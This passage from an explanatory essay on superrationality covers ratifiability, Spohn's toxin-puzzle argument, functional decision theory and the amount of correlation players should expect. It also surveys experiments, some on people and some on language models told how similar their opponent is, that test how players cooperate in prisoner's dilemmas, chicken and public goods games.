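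His result depends on assuming that reflection removes the correlation, however the two players came to be alike. He acknowledges that it sometimes won't, and says the two theories can still conflict when a player expects not to be fully effective as an agent. They can also conflict if a predictor knows more about how the player decides than she does.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey set out evidential decision theory in his book *The Logic of Decision*. Skyrms (1990) writes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that examples like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the best act is not always the one with the highest evidential expected value. Jeffrey therefore added a requirement that an act be *ratifiable*, meaning that it is the best act given that one has chosen it. Dorst notes in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that more sophisticated versions of evidential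 decision theory often include this requirement.

To apply the test, a player imagines that she has made her final decision, takes account of what this tells her about the other player, and then asks whether to carry it out. Suppose that her twin reaches the same decision as she does 95 percent of the time:

| Imagined decision | Value of then cooperating | Value of then defecting |
|---|---|---|
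| Cooperate | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Defect | 0.15 | 1.20 |

If a player has decided to cooperate, she would do better to defect, so cooperating is not ratifiable. If she has decided to defect, she should go ahead. The more similar her twin is to her, the more attractive it is to back out of cooperating. With a perfect twin, a player who has decided to cooperate gets 3 by doing so and expects 5 by defecting.

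Ratifiability treats a player's decision as evidence about her twin, but not what she does afterwards. If she decides to cooperate and then defects, she still expects her twin to do what she expected before she backed out. In Spohn's dependency equilibrium, by contrast, a lapse can be evidence that the other player will lapse too.

### Second thoughts that both players have

If a player who backs out got the idea by reasoning about the game, a twin who reasons the same way will probably have got it too.

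Suppose both players have decided to cooperate, and each has a 10 percent chance of changing her mind. If they change their minds independently, cooperating is worth 2.70 and defecting 4.60. If they always change their minds together, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. Cooperating is better if there is more than a 49 percent chance that their changes of mind are linked in this way. The friends who agreed with Hofstadter until the end could justify defecting only if they thought their last-minute change of mind was probably independent of the other players'.

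Oesterheld makes a similar point about players who hope to be the exception. A player called Dennis might conclude that the rational policy is "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". But every other player has the same reason to exempt themselves, so if Dennis's reasoning is evidence of anything, it is evidence that everyone will defect.

This also limits the tickle defence. An exact copy shares both my inclination and the steps by which I get from it to an act. So even after I have noticed my inclination, my act is still evidence about the copy's, unless the inclination settles the act completely and leaves me nothing to decide. While anything remains open, I can't observe the result of my reasoning in advance, because the only sure way to find it out is to finish reasoning.

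The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that a person who is still deliberating has no degree of belief about what she will do. That would make Skyrms's model inapplicable, since it starts with the player's probability of each act. But it would also undermine the evidential case for cooperating, because the probability that the other player cooperates given that I do is normally defined by dividing by the probability that I cooperate.

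James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, replied that people may assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. He added that someone who regards herself as free need not base those probabilities on her earlier evidence about what she will do. If he is right, a player can notice a strong inclination to defect without treating her decision as settled.

Reflection can therefore break a correlation that comes from a shared inclination, as in Neal's groups, but not one between exact copies, who share every step of their reasoning. Most pairs of people fall between these cases, and whether they should cooperate depends on how much of the later reasoning they share.

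### Spohn's change of mind

Spohn was, in his own words, an "ardent two-boxer" from 1976. He accepted the standard explanation that two-boxers end up poorer because the predictor rewards irrationality. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he rejects that explanation as self-pitying and argues that even causal decision theorists should take one box.

He begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention at midnight, so by noon you will have no reason to drink. Since you can see this tonight, it seems you can't form the intention.

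Spohn replies that being truly decided includes refusing to reconsider. Your decision tonight then has two effects: the scanner detects it, and you drink tomorrow. You should make that decision because $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness. On this account, a player who applies Jeffrey's test and backs out had never fully decided.

Spohn then treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. In Eells's account, some unknown earlier factor causes both the prediction and your decision, and your decision causes your act. Once you know your decision, the act tells you nothing more about the prediction. Spohn proposes that the decision causes both the act and the prediction, in which case you should judge the decision by everything it causes, including the million.

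A hypothetical case about smoking shows the difference. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking is harmless, you may as well smoke. But if the desire itself caused cancer by a separate route, you would be better off without the desire, and then you wouldn't smoke.

The weak point, as Spohn admits, is that you may not hear about the boxes until after the prediction. He suggests that you could have been committed to taking only one box all along, simply by being rational, and only discover this when you reflect. He compares this commitment to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you have probably held for years without thinking about it.

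Spohn's 2007 paper had already sketched how this might justify cooperation. The players' decisions are linked by a joint cause, and each player is free to keep or break the link. She can rationally cooperate if she keeps it, but defects if she breaks it.

This is harder to accept than the argument about Newcomb's problem. A predictor might have observed your steady commitment to taking one box, but a fellow prisoner hasn't observed any such commitment. Your decision doesn't cause hers, so something earlier has to cause both, as in Eells's account, and knowing about that earlier cause could screen off your decision from hers.

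Spohn's argument works best when a player can decide before the correlation forms. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a player learns that she will be copied tonight and will play against her copies tomorrow. If she is a causal decision theorist, she would commit herself to cooperation before the copying, by self-hypnosis if necessary, because her copies will inherit the commitment. The same reasoning gives her no grounds to cooperate with a stranger or with a copy made yesterday.

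### Whether cooperating was ever an option

Finney's objection from dominance amounts to saying that Hofstadter's argument begs the question by assuming that rational players can cooperate. In Finney's view, they have only one act available, and Hofstadter noticed one constraint on them but overlooked another.

Binmore allows the players all four outcomes, but objects that a player can't rule out the two in which they act differently before she has worked out what to do. Rational players end up acting alike because of how they reason, so their acting alike can't be a premise of that reasoning.

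Spohn accepts Hofstadter's conclusion, but he too thinks the short version of the argument assumes it, because similar players also act alike when they both defect.

Hofstadter answers that his letter "demanded reasoning". The players have to work out which act is rational, so nobody can rule out cooperation before they have done so. This is a fair reply to Finney, who treats the dominance rule as part of the definition of rationality even though the two sides disagree about that rule. But Hofstadter's own rule, to compare only the uniform outcomes, is equally in dispute.

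Finney gave this argument less weight than the fact that superrationality had persuaded almost nobody in more than twenty years. Expert opinion is more evenly divided than that suggests, at least if Lewis is right that taking one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperating with a twin are the same position. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30 percent favoured taking both boxes and 20 percent favoured taking one, although specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

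### Treating both choices as one computation

In a comment on gwern's post, Alex Flint picked out the passage about schoolchildren and division. He took its central idea to be that people's decision routines are part of the physical world, so we can reason about them and conclude that someone else's is similar to our own. Yudkowsky had built his "timeless decision theory" around this idea, and he and the computer scientist Nate Soares later developed it into functional decision theory.

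A functional decision theorist treats her decision as the output of a mathematical function. She asks which output would have the best results, given that anything else computing the same function will produce the same output. When she plays against an exact copy, cooperating gives her 3 and defecting gives her 1. She can't get 5, because the function would have to give two different outputs for the same input.

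Screening off doesn't undermine this argument, because the argument doesn't rely on her act as evidence. However well she knows her own inclinations, her copy still computes the same function. Ratifiability doesn't undermine it either, because backing out at the last moment would be a different output of that function, so her copy would back out too. The argument also gives her no reason to avoid chewing gum, since a gene doesn't compute her decision function.

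The difficulty comes when the two computations are similar but not identical. If a player's function outputs "cooperate", to evaluate defecting she has to suppose that it outputs "defect", which is mathematically false. She then has to decide what else would be different.

Arithmetic raises the same puzzle. Suppose that 507 ÷ 13 were 40 instead of 39. Then 1,014 ÷ 26, which is the same division with both numbers doubled, would presumably be 40 as well. But it is unclear whether 494 ÷ 13 would still be 38. Functional decision theorists have no agreed method for answering such questions, so they have no agreed way to tell how Bob's program would act if Ann's slightly different one gave another output. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, which covers the wider family of such theories, reports that their supporters deny that the rational choice can ever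 be undefined. But without a rule for similar computations, they can't yet say what that choice is in many cases.

Oesterheld doubts that anyone will find a simple general principle. He thinks the answer will have to come from a full solution to decision theory, together with a theory of how an agent should learn about a world it is part of. He notes that people already judge many cases well. For example, if you see Anna bandage her injured right arm with her left hand, you expect Bob, who has hurt his left arm, to use his right hand.

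But such judgements don't give players the number they need to tell whether they are similar enough to cooperate. FairBot avoids this problem by searching for a proof of what the other program will do.

### How much correlation to expect

Even a strong correlation may stop mattering if a player has other information, as in Oesterheld's story of the postal worker. He writes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapting a phrase of Paul Almond's.

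A calculation shows how much knowledge it takes to remove this power. Suppose your choice matches the other player's 90 percent of the time, whichever act you choose. An informant then tells you what she will do, and is equally reliable whatever either of you chooses:

| Informant's accuracy | Told that she will cooperate: value of cooperating / defecting | Told that she will defect: value of cooperating / defecting |
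|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.92 / 2.23 | 2.08 / 1.11 |
| 90% | 2.96 / 3.00 | 1.50 / 1.05 |
| 95% | 2.98 / 3.71 | 0.96 / 1.02 |

If an informant is right 80 percent of the time, you do best to cooperate whatever you hear. At 90 percent, a report that the other player will cooperate is just enough to make you defect, because you then have a good enough chance of getting 5. A report that they will defect has the same effect only when the informant is nearly 95 percent reliable. Your likeness to the other player thus stops being enough reason to cooperate once your information about them is roughly as reliable as that likeness.

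Oesterheld's remedy is to act as you would have committed to act before you heard the news. This can require you to choose a known loss, as in a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average. Once you have seen tails, paying only costs you $100, but Oesterheld's policy still requires it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same policy can require you to cooperate with someone you know will probably defect.

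He also considers whether your choice might be negatively correlated with other people's, so that your cooperating makes theirs less likely. This can't be the general pattern in a large group. If Ann always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob the opposite of Carol, then Ann and Carol always make the same choice. Among twenty players who are each as likely to cooperate as to defect, the average correlation between two players can be as high as 1 but no lower than −1/19.

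A positive correlation may still be weak. Oesterheld doubts that people on Earth are often similar enough for superrationality to guide them. He says that even if he received a letter like Hofstadter's, he would not think his decision determined the others' with near certainty. He also points out that if you act for a particular reason, such as Hofstadter's argument for cooperating, you learn nothing about how people who don't know or care about that reason will act.

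Two people who both accept the argument aren't necessarily correlated. They share a conditional rule, to cooperate if their choices are tied strongly enough, but sharing the rule doesn't make the condition true. Some supporters of superrationality would defect against a fellow supporter for this reason.

The obvious reply is that the fellow supporter is likely to have the same doubt. If so, the doubt itself makes their choices correlated, and both should cooperate. But if each thinks she reached her doubt independently, both will defect, and seeing the other defect will give neither a reason to think she was wrong.

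## Comparing the theory with how people and language models choose

Experiments can show whether real players defect as soon as the match between them is less than perfect, as brilee feared, or cooperate gradually less as the other player becomes less like them. The experiments can't show which choice is rational, because a causal decision theorist who learns that most people cooperate with their twins can still conclude that those people are making a mistake.

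People cooperate for many reasons, including kindness and a wish to look good, so we can learn little from counting cooperators about how they reason. The useful experiments vary something that should change an evidential decision theorist's choice but not a causal decision theorist's, such as whether a player already knows the other's move or how alike the two players are.

### Learning the other player's move

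Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, studied people who played a series of one-shot dilemmas, each against a different opponent. According to *Balanced Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks*, the experimenters sometimes told a player that she had been randomly chosen for a "bonus group" and would learn her opponent's move before choosing her own. Players cooperated 3 percent of the time when they knew their opponent had defected, 16 percent when they knew their opponent had cooperated, and 37 percent when they didn't know their opponent's move.

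If players who didn't know the other player's choice had decided by comparing the two possible cases, between 3 and 16 percent of them would have cooperated, however likely they thought each case was. Under what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle, someone who would defect in either case should also defect when she doesn't know which case she is in. The actual cooperation rate was at least 21 percentage points above that range.

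An evidential decision theorist could behave this way without inconsistency. Her own choice is evidence about the other player's move only while she doesn't know that move, so once she learns it, she defects, like the player in Oesterheld's story who hears from the postal worker. Oesterheld's remedy was to act as one would have committed to act before hearing the news, but few of these players did so, since 84 percent defected against a known cooperator.

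Shafir and Tversky explain the pattern differently. They think that people facing uncertainty often fail to consider each possible case properly, and that many players cooperated because they hadn't worked out what they would do in each one. They explain choices in Newcomb's problem in the same way.

Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, set the result beside later ones from Croson, from Li and Taplin, from Busemeyer and colleagues, and from Hristova and Grinberg. Their figures give these cooperation rates:

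| Experiment | Other known to defect | Other known to cooperate | Other's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Croson | 33% | 68% | 70% |
| Li and Taplin | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Busemeyer and colleagues | 9% | 16% | 34% |
| Hristova and Grinberg | 3% | 7% | 12% |

Cooperation was highest in every experiment when the other player's move was unknown, but in three of them it was only 2 to 5 percentage points higher than when the other player was known to have cooperated. In Croson's experiment, most people cooperated when they knew the other player had, which neither decision theory recommends to a player who cares only about her own payoff.

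### Expecting others to do the same

In *Evidential Reasoning in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Acevedo and Krueger (2005) considered whether players treat their own choice as evidence of what the other player will choose. Their central idea is that people project their own preferences and intentions onto others who seem close to them. Krueger (2008) writes that most people strongly expect members of their own group to act as they do, but have no firm expectation about members of other groups. Projection gives a player a high match probability, which makes cooperating look worthwhile. Such a player reasons much like Neal's ignorant player, who treats her own choice as a sample of one.

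The two psychologists' evidence suggests that people project onto human partners but not onto non-human ones. People also project when they have other things on their minds, and don't seem to notice doing it. That makes projection more like a habit than like Hofstadter's deliberate argument.

In the last of three experiments in *Perceptions of Self and Other in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, players who projected their attitudes onto others were more likely to cooperate, and concern for reputation or self-image did not explain the difference. But the decision to cooperate could instead cause the projection, since someone who has decided to cooperate out of kindness may then assume that others are kind too.

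A player who projects her own choice onto others can expect her partner to match it more often than the pairing makes likely. If an experimenter pairs people at random and 37 percent of them cooperate, both cooperators and defectors will meet a cooperator about 37 percent of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the cooperators would average 1.11 and the defectors 2.48. Defenders of evidential reasoning accept that partners' choices are uncorrelated once everyone has chosen. But they reply that a player has to choose before she knows how common cooperation is, and that her own inclination is then a fair clue to how common it is.

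### Changing both similarity and payoffs

The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed that a player cooperates if she thinks the other is likely enough to match her, with the same payoff-dependent threshold that comes to 5/7 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. He tested this on 215 undergraduates, using two payoff tables with different thresholds, and led some players to see their opponent as more similar to them than others did. They cooperated at these rates:

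| | Low perceived similarity | High perceived similarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold of 63%** | 33% | 59% |
| **Threshold of 80%** | 25% | 34% |

As Fischer predicted, players cooperated more when they saw their opponent as similar, and also when the threshold was lower. In another comparison, greater similarity raised cooperation from 67 to 80 percent at the lower threshold and from 40 to 70 percent at the higher one.

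A group can respond gradually in this way even if each member switches abruptly. If everyone in the table followed Fischer's rule exactly, then in the high-similarity condition 59 percent of players must have put the chance of a match above 63 percent, and 34 percent must have put it above 80 percent. The quarter of players whose estimates fell between 63 and 80 percent would cooperate under one payoff table and defect under the other.

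The rule probably doesn't explain all of the cooperation. A quarter of the players cooperated with a supposedly dissimilar opponent when the threshold was 80 percent, and they probably didn't all think a match was that likely. Changing the payoffs can also affect people who ignore correlation, because it changes how much a cooperator gives up and how much her partner gains.

The effect of similarity is better evidence, but it could also be explained by people being kinder to those who resemble them. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday, even though a shared birthday is no reason to expect the same move in a prisoner's dilemma.

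### Groups that depend on their weakest member

In Wolf's Dilemma, one person who wavers ruins things for everyone. In 1990, the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested people on games with a similar weak link, where each player's payoff depends on the lowest effort anyone makes. Everyone does best if all make a high effort, but nobody wants to work harder than the rest. Large groups fell to the worst equilibrium, while pairs did better.

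Group size matters in the same direction in Wolf's Dilemma. A player who holds the uniform belief from global games refrains from pushing the button in a pair but pushes it in a group of twenty.

The groups in the experiment played repeatedly and could react to earlier results. Their cooperation declined, which shows that experience can lead players to stop cooperating. This differs from Hofstadter's reverberant doubt, in which players talk themselves out of cooperating before anyone has moved.

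### Telling language models how similar they are

Strangers in a laboratory have little reason to expect to make the same choice, but two language models can be copies of the same system or have learned from overlapping data. In an experiment published in August 2026, Kundu and colleagues varied only the similarity they reported to a model. They tested nine models on a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 3 points, mutual cooperators get 2 each, mutual defectors get 1 each and a lone cooperator gets 0.

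The researchers instructed each model to maximise its own points. They told it how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, and that the other player could see this figure too. Each model gave a probability of cooperating, and the researchers collected ten answers at every step.

An earlier version of the prompt stated only that "you are X% similar to your opponent". The models interpreted this in incompatible ways. Some took it to mean general similarity in style or values, and others took it as the chance that the two answers were correlated, or that both came from the same probability distribution. The final wording therefore specified similarity in how the two players reason and reach conclusions about the same strategic problem.

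Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas. Repetition makes a large difference. In ten-round games, Anthropic's models cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time and Google's 8 to 57 percent, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026).

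Similarity figures changed the choices of most models:

| Model | What happened as stated similarity rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Rose from no cooperation to full cooperation, with a sharp final switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Rose from no cooperation to full cooperation over several steps |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from no cooperation to full cooperation |
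| GPT-4o | Mixed the two acts throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most, at 70%, when similarity was 80%, then fell to zero |

The first six models in the table reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 percent similarity. None of them went back to defecting when the stated similarity was 90 percent instead of 100, so their cooperation was less fragile than brilee feared. The intermediate rates are rough because each is based on only ten answers. If a model's true cooperation rate were 70 percent, the rate measured in a sample that small would typically be off by about 15 points.

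### Where the models should switch

As with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold depends on what the other player does when their choice isn't tied to yours. If they choose independently, cooperating is better with this experiment's payoffs when the chance of a tie is above 50 percent, however likely an independent player is to cooperate. If they always do the opposite of what you do, the threshold is 75 percent.

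The researchers tested similarity in steps of ten percentage points, so a model using the first threshold would cooperate fully from 60 percent similarity, and one using the second from 80 percent. The six models reached full cooperation at levels ranging from 60 to 80 percent. Both assumptions appeared in the models' written reasoning, the first more often.

Other payoffs separate the two assumptions better. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit of having a cooperative partner by 3 points and by 8 points:

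| Payoffs: lone defector, both cooperate, both defect, lone cooperator | Threshold if an unmatched player chooses independently | Threshold if an unmatched player does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 6, 5, 1, 0 | 20% | 60% |
| 11, 10, 1, 0 | 10% | 55% |

With the larger benefits, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began to cooperate almost fully at a point between 10 and 30 percent similarity. That point fits the assumption of an independent opponent and is far below the thresholds for a contrary opponent. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or by 10 leaves the thresholds unchanged, and it had no real effect on the models' choices. GPT 5.4 mini defected whatever the payoffs.

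Another version of the experiment replaced the points with a ranking of the four outcomes, which isn't enough information to calculate a threshold. The models mostly made up payoffs, usually 3, 2, 1 and 0, and reasoned as before, but they cooperated much less often around the switching point.

None of these payoff tables can test the gradual decline that the similarity equilibrium predicts for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. That decline occurs because defecting gains a player more against a cooperator (2) than against a defector (1). In every table with numbers that the researchers used, the two gains are equal (both 1, or both 3 or 10 in the multiplied versions). When the gains are equal, the theory predicts a sudden switch, which the more abrupt models showed.

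### What more reasoning does

Kundu and colleagues ran Gemini at four levels of reasoning effort. With low effort, it moved from defecting to cooperating over the widest range of similarity. With high effort, it switched sharply at 50 percent similarity, as the theory recommends.

Huttegger argued that a player who keeps reflecting will eventually stop seeing her choice as evidence about anyone else's. Longer reasoning did not have that effect on Gemini, but the experiment was a weak test of his argument. The researchers gave the model a figure for how similar the players were, so it didn't need to work this out, and nothing it learned about its own inclinations could change the figure.

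Researchers had reported that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less in such dilemmas. Kundu and colleagues also cite evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found that more capable models favoured evidential decision theory more. These findings are compatible because an evidential decision theorist defects against an independent player and cooperates with a sufficiently similar one.

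Claude Haiku 4.5 is the main exception among the models that responded to similarity. In one answer at 80 percent similarity, it cooperated after calculating that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, which assumes a contrary opponent. In an answer at 100 percent, it reasoned that both players think identically and that defecting is dominant for both, so both will defect. This is Finney's argument, which GPT 5.4 mini also used at 100 percent.

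To examine the reasoning on a larger scale, the researchers had another language model check each answer for seventeen kinds of justification. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout. Superrational reasoning became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96 percent of answers, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. Kindness towards similar players is therefore a less likely explanation here than in Fischer's experiment, at least if the written reasoning reflects how the models chose. The models' agreement with Hofstadter is only weak evidence that he was right, because their training text probably includes his argument.

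### Changes of wording and more players

A player who is "10 percent different" is also 90 percent similar, so the wording shouldn't matter. When Kundu and colleagues described differences instead of similarities, Gemini hardly changed and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. But Claude defected at every level, and Gemma cooperated only when the stated difference was zero. As brilee predicted, even a 10 percent difference, the smallest tested, ended Gemma's cooperation. The payoffs hadn't changed, so the cause was how Gemma interpreted the figure.

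Adding a third player also reduced cooperation. In the three-player public goods game, contributing is worthwhile above 50 percent similarity, the same threshold as in the two-player game. Gemini contributed at high rates from 60 percent similarity. But Gemma contributed only at 100 percent similarity, neither Gemma nor DeepSeek contributed more than 42 percent of the time at any similarity level, and Claude never contributed.

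Kundu and colleagues suggest that the models may have focused on the chance that both other players follow, which is only 25 percent when each has a 50 percent chance of following. That is the relevant probability in Wolf's Dilemma, but not in this game, where even one follower helps. The incentive to contribute is also weaker than the incentive to cooperate in the two-player game. At 60 percent similarity, a player gains 0.1 units by contributing, compared with 0.2 points by cooperating in the two-player game.

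In chicken, the theory recommends going straight 10 percent of the time at zero similarity, and less often as similarity rises. Most models swerved about 90 percent of the time when given no similarity figure, and always swerved when given nearly any figure. At zero similarity, however, Gemini swerved only 70 percent of the time and Gemma never did. Their reasoning was that a completely different player won't make the same choice, so it is safe to go straight. But zero similarity means the other player chooses independently, so going straight would be very dangerous.

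### Responding to meaningless scores

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about what the other player will do. Kundu and colleagues tested whether models take this into account by telling them that the score came from a particular set of questions, or "benchmark". Some benchmarks were relevant to the game, such as questions about Newcomb's problem. Others were much less relevant, such as a questionnaire about how much someone would like to drive a bus.

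The source of the similarity score made little difference. When the prompt named any benchmark, Claude stopped defecting at high similarity, and it generally cooperated at high rates when the score was 60 percent or higher.

Two of the benchmarks were random. The prompt explained that an outside process had tossed coins or rolled dice for each player, and that the score counted how often the two sequences agreed. Such a score contains no information about either player, yet Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when it was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the score as meaningless, but when the two sequences agreed completely, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent. The people who were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday may have made a similar mistake.

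In a separate test, three models cooperated when told only that somebody had calculated a similarity score, not what the score was. A theory in which cooperation depends on the strength of the correlation can't justify this unless the models already had some reason to think the score was high.

The researchers then replaced invented scores with measured ones. They gave five models 150 questions from each of four benchmarks and used each pair's rate of agreement as its score in the prisoner's dilemma. Alternatively, they had each model read the other's answers and explanations and judge how similar it was to the other. Since mutual defection gives 1 point and mutual cooperation gives 2, the average payoffs show how far the players got towards full cooperation:

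| Benchmark | Score from rate of agreement | Score from the models' own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult academic questions | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| Newcomb-like problems | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Personality | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |

The same five models, playing the same game, almost always defected when the researchers compared their answers on difficult academic questions, and mostly cooperated when the comparison was about personality or morals. The models also tended to judge themselves similar to others after reading the others' explanations, even when their answers to the academic questions rarely agreed.

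A model that mistakes such scores for a match probability can do badly. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every stated similarity, so if Gemini is told that the two are 90 percent similar and cooperates, Gemini gets 0 and GPT gets 3. Agreement on personality questions doesn't show that GPT will reason as Gemini does in the dilemma.

### Working out similarity without being told

Models may also infer a correlation from what they know about the other player. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices correlated with theirs as they did with copies of themselves. Their apparent preference for copies depended on the correlation they expected, and being the same model mattered only as a sign of it. This is what Hofstadter's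 argument requires, since it depends on whether the players reason alike, not on who they are.

The seven models differed a great deal in other ways, and some responded in opposite directions to the same instruction to be "rational". Still, after Cuhel and colleagues tested a model on five to ten scenarios, their predictions accounted for about half of the variation in its other decisions, on average.

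In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that planned ahead and could infer from records of earlier play whether another agent behaved as they did. The two agents had either played each other before or separately played the same set of scripted characters, which let them compare behaviour without having influenced one another. The agents consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas.

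Histories of this kind give a player better evidence than a percentage does, because she can see how the other player chose. But besides how similar its partner is, an agent might learn from them that the partner usually cooperates. That alone would give an evidential decision theorist less reason to cooperate, just as knowing the other's move did for players in Shafir and Tversky's experiment.

Meulemans and colleagues (2025) distinguish equilibria that depend on what agents believe about their similarity from those that account for their true similarity. Two models that cooperate because their coin tosses agreed could be in the first kind of equilibrium, with each choosing the best action given a false belief about their similarity. They would be in the second kind only if they also happened to reason alike.
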